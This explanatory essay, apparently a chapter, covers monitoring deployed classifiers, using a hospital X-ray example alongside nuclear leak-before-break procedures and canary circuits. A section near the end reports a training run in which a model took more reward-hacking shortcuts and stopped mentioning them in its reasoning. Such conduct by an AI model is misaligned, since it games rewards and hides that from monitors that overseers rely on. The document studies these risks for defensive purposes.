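Since a model cannot reliably evaluate its own output, engineers need signals from outside it and proof that those signals will appear before the model fails. Nuclear engineers have a procedure for proving that a pipe will show warning signs before it breaks.

### Leak before break

If a high-pressure pipe in a nuclear plant broke suddenly, it could whip around and damage safety equipment, so plants surround such pipes with heavy restraints and barriers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets an owner remove these if analysis shows that the pipe would leak noticeably long before it could break, which engineers call leak-before-break. The NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007) sets out the main steps:

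1. Assume a crack right through the pipe wall, at the place with the worst combination of stress and material. Make it long enough to leak ten times the smallest amount that the plant's detectors can sense.
2. Calculate the critical length, at which the pipe would break under its normal loads plus those of a severe earthquake. This must be at least twice the length of the assumed crack.
3. Check that the assumed crack stays stable under 1.4 times those combined loads. The factor drops to 1.0 if the engineers added the loads as absolute values, because that sum already treats loads that would partly cancel as if they all pulled the same way.

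For example, if the detectors can sense a leak of 2 litres a minute, the assumed crack has to leak ten times that, or 20 litres a minute. If a crack must be 12 cm long to leak that much and the critical length is 30 cm, the ratio is 2.5 and the pipe passes the second step. The factor of ten allows for particles that plug the crack, errors in predicting the leak, and people who inspect too rarely.

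The result depends on what caused the crack. In *Barrier Integrity Research Program*, Kupperman, Sheen and colleagues (2004) reviewed leaks in US reactors and reported that stress corrosion cracks, which grow under the combined effect of tension and water chemistry, are tighter than fatigue cracks and leak less at the same length. If such a crack had to be 20 cm long to leak 20 litres a minute, the ratio would be only 1.5 and the pipe would fail the test.

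The owner must therefore also rule out causes that could break the pipe without a useful leak, such as water hammer (a sudden pressure surge) and creep (the slow stretching of hot metal). A pipe with active stress corrosion qualifies only with further proof, which usually means two separate countermeasures. *Future Directions for Using the Leak-Before-Break Concept in Regulatory Assessments* (Wilkowski, 2009) identifies long cracks around the inner surface of a pipe as the greatest threat to leak-before-break. Stress corrosion is the most common cause of these cracks, yet no design code for nuclear piping deals with it directly. Wilkowski adds that nobody can be sure the present countermeasures will last through a plant life of 60 years or more.

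### The same conditions for a classifier

A hospital that lets software report normal X-rays without a radiologist is also removing a protection because it trusts a warning. It could try to meet similar conditions:

| Condition for the pipe | Equivalent for the classifier | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed crack leaks ten times the detectable amount | The warning signal is far above the smallest detectable change | A law that links the signal to the error rate |
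| The assumed crack is at most half the critical size | The signal is this strong by the time half the margin for error has gone | A way to know how much damage a new kind of image does |
| The crack stays stable under 1.4 times the combined loads | A partly degraded classifier stays within its limit in an unusually bad season | An upper limit on how unusual future images can be |
| Water hammer, creep and active corrosion are ruled out | Nobody changes scanners, software or diagnostic standards without notice | A physical barrier to such changes, so the hospital has to rely on procedures |
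| The analysis uses the pipe as built, and plant changes may require a new one | Engineers test the installed system and repeat the test after every update | Nothing |

The hospital can check the first two conditions for the new group of patients in the earlier example. The classifier misreads 25% of their X-rays, so it fails when their share of the images reaches 15%. At half that share, 7.5%, an OOD detector that flags 60% of their images and 5% of the others would raise about 289 extra flags a week. The smallest rise the hospital can reliably detect, at three standard deviations, is about 58 flags. The rise is therefore five times the detectable minimum at 7.5%, and it reaches ten times the minimum only as the classifier fails.

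For the third condition, suppose the worst flu season on record added one percentage point to the error rate. When the classifier has used half its margin, its error rate is 6.5%. A season 1.4 times as bad would add 1.4 points, raising the rate to 7.9%, just inside the limit. However, nothing about flu or classifiers justifies the factor of 1.4.

The first calculation also depends on an invented error rate of 25%. If the classifier misread 60% of the new patients' X-rays and the detector flagged them just as often, the classifier would fail when their share reached 5.5%. At half that share, the signal would be less than twice the smallest detectable amount. These patients resemble a stress corrosion crack, which does more damage for the same leak. Nobody can measure the error rate on future patients in advance, whereas engineers can study cracks in a laboratory.

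### Probe tasks

The easiest safeguard is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Each morning and after every software update, the hospital could run 200 archived X-rays through the whole system, from the raw file to the final answer. A fixed classifier should give the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so even one larger change reveals a fault. A preprocessing bug that reversed black and white would show up before the system read any new patient's image.

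In the experiment with deliberately damaged language models, a fixed sample of text revealed the damage almost as soon as any other monitor did. Intermittent faults are harder to catch. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, would affect at least one of 200 probes about 80% of the time. But a language model's answers normally vary, so one odd answer would be weak evidence of a fault.

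Probes cannot detect concept shift because their stored labels are as old as the classifier. If radiologists start to treat faint shadows as abnormal, an archived X-ray with a faint shadow keeps its old label, "normal". The classifier still outputs "normal", so the probe score stays perfect. Probes also miss a new group of patients, since the archive contains none of their images.

Engineers can make probes more informative by changing them to match what is happening in service. Leest and colleagues do this by reproducing an observed change on old labelled data. Their method estimates both current accuracy and how much accuracy a repair to the data pipeline would restore, so engineers can fix the most harmful fault first. They tested it on real datasets with simulated faults.

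### A companion that should fail first

Electronics engineers sometimes deliberately build parts that fail early. *Enabling electronic prognostics using thermal data* (Vichare and Pecht, 2007) describes "canary" circuits that sit on the same chip as the circuit they protect and experience the same voltage, temperature and humidity. A canary has a narrower path for the current, so it runs hotter and wears out sooner. Engineers calibrate how much sooner it wears out, and can use several canaries with paths of different widths to estimate how long the main circuit has left.

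*In Situ Interconnect Failure Prediction Using Canaries* (Chauhan, Mathew and colleagues, 2014) describes a canary for solder joints, a resistor on specially shaped pads that fails before the joints it protects. *An Analytical Model for Developing a Canary Device* (Mathew, 2015) uses test data to show that a resistor with less solder could predict the failure of a different kind of component. Mathew also worked out how the number of canaries affects the chance of missing a failure. A canary warns only of the kind of wear engineers designed it for.

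A hospital could copy the idea by running a deliberately weaker classifier on the same X-rays. This is only a proposal for learned systems, and the experiments by Holzinger and Colletti and by Vela and colleagues are evidence against it, because simpler or initially less accurate models sometimes degraded more slowly. A weaker classifier may therefore degrade too late to warn that the main one is failing.

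A broken canary circuit is also easy to detect, but a failing classifier keeps giving answers that look normal. The hospital would need labels to find the companion's errors. Without labels, it could only count how often the two classifiers disagree, and it would not know which was wrong.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a different companion model, a small "shadow" that engineers fit to recent labelled data. If the shadow is much more accurate than the deployed model, conditions have probably changed since the deployed model was trained. If both do badly, the labels or the data pipeline may be at fault, but a new scanner whose images are too blurred for anyone to read would have the same effect, so the comparison is only a first clue. The method can detect a change in diagnostic standards, but its labels cost as much as those for an audit.

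### Models that fail together

The hospital could instead buy a second, equally good classifier from another company and have radiologists review every disagreement. How well this works depends on how often both are wrong about the same image. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this with a standard formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

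Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both error rates at 5% and no correlation, the classifiers would both be wrong on two or three of the 1,000 daily images. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both be wrong on about 20. Radiologists would then review about 60 disagreements a day and find 30 of the main classifier's 50 errors.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs had a larger effect. Independence would matter more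 to the hospital because its classifiers make fewer errors. By the formula, the same drop in correlation would cut their shared errors from about 20 a day to 15.

Other studies find that models share many errors even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

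*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. An unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that affects the correlation between humans too.

One check can prove, without any labels, that two models share some errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, both are wrong about the same one. In tests using the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that a pair accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. But if both models answer that 61 is larger and not smaller, the check finds no contradiction, so models trained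 to be consistent may pass it no matter how often they are wrong.

A second classifier is also no help with a new diagnostic standard if its training labels are as old as the first one's.

### Making confidence depend on distance

The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Distance-aware training is meant to prevent this by constraining the network so that different inputs get different features. It then lowers confidence as an input gets further from the training data. This can make confidence less accurate on ordinary images, as it did in the satellite experiment for the Gaussian process, which uses distance in this way.

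*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes CANARY, which adds a distance measure to an existing classifier without retraining it or using a companion model. It addresses a weakness of maximum softmax probability, the usual confidence score. In one network with 768 features, this score responds to small feature changes along one direction but hardly at all to changes along the 767 directions perpendicular to it.

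CANARY works in four steps:

1. Take the training images that the classifier got right, and remove the 512 directions in which their features vary most. These mostly separate the classes, which the confidence score already measures.
2. For a new image, use the remaining directions to measure its distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the confidence and the distance to ranks between 0 and 1, by comparison with validation images that the classifier got right. A low rank means unusually low confidence or an unusually large distance.
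4. Combine the two ranks:

score = w log(confidence rank) + (1 − w) log(distance rank)

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images. If w is 0.8, an image whose confidence and distance ranks are both 0.6 scores −0.51. Lowering only the distance rank to 0.01 gives −1.33, about the same as lowering only the confidence rank to 0.2. So a confident answer can still get a low score if the image is unusual for its predicted class.

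Shin and Kim compared CANARY with confidence alone in 385 combinations of network and shifted data. CANARY ranked answers at least as well in 382 and only slightly worse in the other three. The gains were largest for natural changes, such as unusual photographs and drawings of familiar objects, and smallest when the original score was already good. For two versions of one network, AUROC rose by only 0.0042 and 0.0008. CANARY improves the detection of doubtful answers with little extra computation.

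### Reserved labels and a limited fallback

The best-supported choice is to keep labeling randomly chosen images and reserve those labels for auditing, because they let the hospital measure the error rate directly. The hospital must never test a retrained classifier on the images used to retrain it.

A hospital can use a signal that is easier to obtain than labels, such as the flag rate, to decide when to collect more labels. Suppose it collects 50 labels a day and increases this to 500 when the flag rate rises. With the new group of patients, it would start collecting more in about the second week. The CUSUM test would then be expected to raise an alarm on about day 67, the same as if the hospital had collected 500 labels a day from the start, because the test's running sum tends to stay near zero until day 49 anyway. If the diagnostic standard changes instead, the flag rate does not rise,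 so the hospital continues to collect only 50 labels a day.

An alarm also needs to lead to some action. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (2020) describes override rules with three parts: a condition on the input, a condition on the network's output, and an action that replaces the output when both conditions hold. The hospital could use this rule:

- Input: the file names a scanner that the hospital has not tested with the classifier.
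- Output: the classifier calls the image normal.
- Action: withhold the report and send the image to a radiologist.

This works on the first image from a new scanner, before anyone has counted an error. It fails if the scanner's name is missing or wrong, or if nobody thought to write a rule for the change.

The fallback should have limited authority. It could withhold reports and send images to radiologists, but not change a diagnosis, move its own threshold or retrain the classifier. A false alarm would then give radiologists more images to read but would not produce a wrong diagnosis, so the hospital needs enough radiologists to handle the extra work. The case for limiting authority rests more on this reasoning than on experiments.

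### Losing a signal by training against it

A warning signal can stop working if developers train a model to suppress the signal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from the development of its Gemini models, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on one of these models. During training, a model can learn to earn rewards through shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in some training it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

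To measure the effect, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

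Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start and mentions 89 of them. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it takes 126 at the end and mentions 80. A monitor that counted only mentions would record a fall of about 10%, even though the number of shortcuts had risen by 26%. This was a single small run, so other models may respond more or less strongly.

The hospital's engineers could make the same mistake without penalising anything if they retrained the classifier ten times and kept the version that declined the fewest images. That version may simply be more confident in its errors. They should keep at least one signal out of both training and model selection. Fresh audit labels are the safest choice, because a classifier can do well on new, randomly chosen images only by getting them right.

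Signals can also weaken without this kind of pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in pre-release model tests.

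### Testing the warning

Engineers can test a monitor by causing failures on purpose. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) did this in a flight simulator. A network learned to steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images recorded between 8 am and noon. The researchers then ran it from 5 pm to 10 pm, as daylight faded. Their monitor raised an alert at 7:25 pm on average, before the network failed. When they misaligned the camera, the network consistently failed, and the monitor took about 19 to 25 time steps to raise an alert. It raised no alerts when nothing changed. According to the paper, no method can guarantee how quickly it will detect an arbitrary change.

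A hospital could test its whole warning system by replaying archived, labelled X-rays as if they were arriving day by day:

1. Fix the classifier, the monitors, every threshold and the definition of failure before the test starts.
2. Replay many periods with no change, to measure the rate of false alarms.
3. Inject gradual changes, such as a growing share of patients from another hospital, and sudden ones, such as images from a new scanner.
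4. Inject label-only changes by keeping the images the same and altering the correct answers.
5. Inject harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of shifting an input that is pure random noise, which changes the data but should not affect accuracy.
6. For each run, record the lead time, and count the failure as missed if the alarm leaves too little time for the repair.

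The replays without change are needed because calculated false alarm rates can be far too low. If flags were independent, a weekly count would be more than three standard deviations above its mean by chance about once in 14 years, but flags may cluster, as errors do.

The engineers who build the monitors should not see some kinds of change until the final test. Otherwise they may tune the system to recognise those particular changes, as happened with the OOD detectors that learned to recognise datasets. One team could build the monitors using blurred images and new scanners, and another could test them with new patients and software faults.

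It also takes many runs to show that missed failures are rare. The hospital needs 59 independent runs without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in 59 runs would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Even then, the result applies only to changes like those the hospital injected, and runs that reuse the same archived images are not fully independent.

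The hospital's complete system might combine flags, daily probes, the scanner rule, and audits that grow from 50 to 500 labels a day when flags rise. The earlier calculations predict these results:

| Injected change | Error rate without a fallback | First useful signal | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients, with their share growing by one point a week | Reaches 8% on day 105 | More flags in about week 2, then an audit alarm on about day 67 | 38 days' lead time, enough for the 30-day repair |
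| New scanner for 400 of the 1,000 daily images | 9% at once | The scanner's name in the first file | Radiologists check its "normal" images, so the fallback prevents most of the harm |
| Update that reverses black and white | Probably far above 8% | Changed probe results | No patient affected, if engineers run the probes before installing the update |
| New standard that makes 40 more answers a day wrong | 9% at once | Audit alarm after about 18 days | Missed failure, with about 700 extra wrong answers |
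| Date printed in the corner of each image | Stays at 5% | Possibly more flags, but usually no audit alarm | Extra audit work, but no unnecessary repair |

Only the audit detects the failure caused by the new standard, and it does so too late. Even if the hospital increased collection to 500 labels a day, it would take about two days to detect the failure. The hospital would do better to require notice of any new standard and stop automatic reporting of the affected cases until it has retrained the classifier.

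The pattern of alarms can also help engineers find the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) uses several monitors and treats the first to raise an alarm as a clue to which component needs attention. In the hospital, changed probe results would point to the software. More flags with unchanged probe results would suggest a change in patients or scanners, and an audit alarm alone would suggest a new standard.

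A final test should include the people who receive the alarm. The expected lead time of 38 days is only eight days longer than the repair takes, so if the message goes unread for two weeks, the repair will finish six days after the classifier fails. An unannounced drill would show how long the staff take to start the repair, and the hospital can subtract that delay from every lead time it measured.
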